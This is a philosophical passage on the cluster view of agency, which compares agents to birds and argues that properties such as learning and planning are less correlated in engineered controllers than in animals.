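Another proposal treats agents as a cluster of things that tend to share certain properties, such as learning, and planning in order to steer towards narrow targets. None of these properties is strictly necessary, so the proposal gives no sharp definition of agency, but it does not put everything on a scale either. Birds form a similar cluster, since most of them fly, sing and build nests, but a penguin does not fly and a cuckoo does not build a nest.

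The cluster view explains why a word without a definition can still be useful. Because the properties usually occur together, someone who sees an animal learn its way through a maze can expect it also to look for food, avoid danger and try another route when one is blocked. A thermostat has a few of the properties, since it senses, acts and corrects errors, but those expectations would be wrong about it. People who hold this view can therefore call it a very weak agent or not an agent, without thinking the choice matters much. They would rather ask which of the properties a particular system has.

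But the properties in the cluster are correlated mainly because evolution has combined them in animals. The correlation is much weaker among controllers, because engineers can add learning without planning, or planning without learning. As people build more such systems, it becomes harder to infer a system's other properties from any one property. Levin's combinations of living and artificial parts would add still more systems with only some of the properties. "Agent" might then become a poor guide to a machine's properties, even if it remained a good word for animals.
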